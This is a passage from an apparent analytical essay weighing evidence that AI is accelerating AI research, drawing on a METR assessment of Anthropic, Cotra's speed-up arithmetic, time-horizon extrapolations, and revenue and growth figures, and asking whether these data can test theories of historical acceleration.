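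The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data and staff. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Some experts had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, who had studied the question closely, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

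Doubling overall progress would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026) works out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, and their growth rates add. If algorithms used to supply half the growth, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate while computing power grows as before. If they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. She then assumes labor and experiments matter equally, as in the square-root model above, so labor has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, she raises her guess to about ten times.

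Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, close to the figure of ten. But in its May review, METR had found an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably. The agreement may be luck.

If algorithms are improving 2.5 or three times as fast, the strict bottleneck described above can't exist at that level, since it would have capped the speed-up at two. This is the best evidence so far against that version of Thorstad's objection. It isn't conclusive, because the low end of METR's range is a speed-up of only about 1.5.

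There are other reasons to be careful with the factor of two. It comes from an index of capabilities, so the meaning of "twice as fast" depends on the index's scale, as it does with chess ratings. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. Anthropic had earlier attributed a jump in capability with its Mythos model to human research, so faster progress isn't necessarily caused by AI.

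More importantly, a single speed-up doesn't show that growth will run away. In all three rows of the table, AI researchers would speed up progress at first. The rows differ in what happens afterward, so to tell them apart, we need to know the pace in at least one more period, with separate figures for spending on chips and staff. Cotra says in her subtitle that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds", but we don't know whether it will compound. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but Anthropic redacted this analysis too.

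### How far the curve can go

A model with a time horizon of 27 hours can't yet do a month's work. Here is what happens if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, and what happens if it returns to the doubling time of seven months that METR had estimated earlier:

| Time from November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 270 hours | about 90 hours |
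| 2 years | 2,700 hours | 290 hours |
| 5 years | 2.8 million hours | 10,000 hours |

After one year the forecasts differ by a factor of three, and in both, machines can do tasks that would take a person two weeks or more. After five years they differ by a factor of more than 270. In one, machines can do tasks that would take a person about five years of full-time work, and in the other, 1,400 years. Nobody could time a person on a 1,400-year task, so human working time is no longer a meaningful unit at that length.

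The doubling time isn't certain even for the recent past. METR's time horizon for March 2025 was about an hour, and growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months rather than 3.6, although the tasks changed in between. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, and predicted that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027. It hadn't returned as of November 2026, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

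The fast period began only about two to three years ago. Tests on other technologies suggest that extrapolating a trend becomes unreliable when the forecast covers a longer period than the data. A projection for the end of 2027 is therefore reasonable, and one for the early 2030s is mostly a guess about whether the pace will hold.

### Revenue and output

AI is not yet producing the explosive growth that Davidson describes, in which the world economy would grow by more than 30% a year. The International Monetary Fund estimated world growth of a little over 3% for 2025, about the same as the year before. American output per hour grew faster in 2024 and 2025 than in the 2010s, but no faster than during the computer boom around 2000.

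*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Suppose one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold each year, while the other starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold, then 5.1-fold, then 6.6-fold, though neither company has sped up. Total growth speeds up in the same way across Hanson's growth eras, as a faster-growing part of the economy comes to make up most of the total.

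Fast growth in a small industry also adds little to world output. An industry that makes up 0.1% of world output adds 0.7 percentage points to growth in a year when it expands eightfold, and less if it takes customers from other industries. Hong and colleagues suggest that the delay also occurs because work at 65% of the required standard still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes. The change can be sudden when a model passes the standard. They dropped a simple chart-making task from their test because a model could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

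Ordinary growth in 2025 is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. Research at an AI company could accelerate for some time before it affected the places where most people work, such as farms, hospitals and building sites. Ordinary growth is better evidence that the feedback between output and ideas, which Roodman wants to project for the whole economy, had not yet resumed.

### Why these data can't test a law of history

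The feedback that Good described begins only when machines can do research, so it can't have made stone tools improve faster or helped farmers spread across Europe. If it is starting now, the 2020s have a cause of acceleration that earlier periods lacked. But the acceleration argument depends on a single process that was already at work in those periods.

Kurzweil could correctly reply that his law predicts a new and faster method of improvement. But we would also expect the same progress if history had no such law and engineers happened to find a way of training machines that works well and attracts a lot of money. Since both explanations predict this progress, it doesn't favor either of them by much.

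A slowdown wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose investors lose confidence in 2028 and time horizons stop growing. Kurzweil could call this a pause between two paradigms, since he sets no limit on how long one may last. It could also fit Roodman's model, which allows for bad luck. Someone who never believed in a law would attribute the slowdown to the investors' loss of confidence.

In the theory that people and ideas drive each other, AI that does research could restore the loop that broke when richer parents began having fewer children. If it did, that would support the theory's claim that more minds produce faster progress. It would still be little evidence of how strong the effect was among foragers, who shared ideas by meeting each other, or among early farmers, whose numbers we don't know. A reliable population figure for 5000 BCE would be better evidence of that, though it wouldn't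 change the forecast for 2027.
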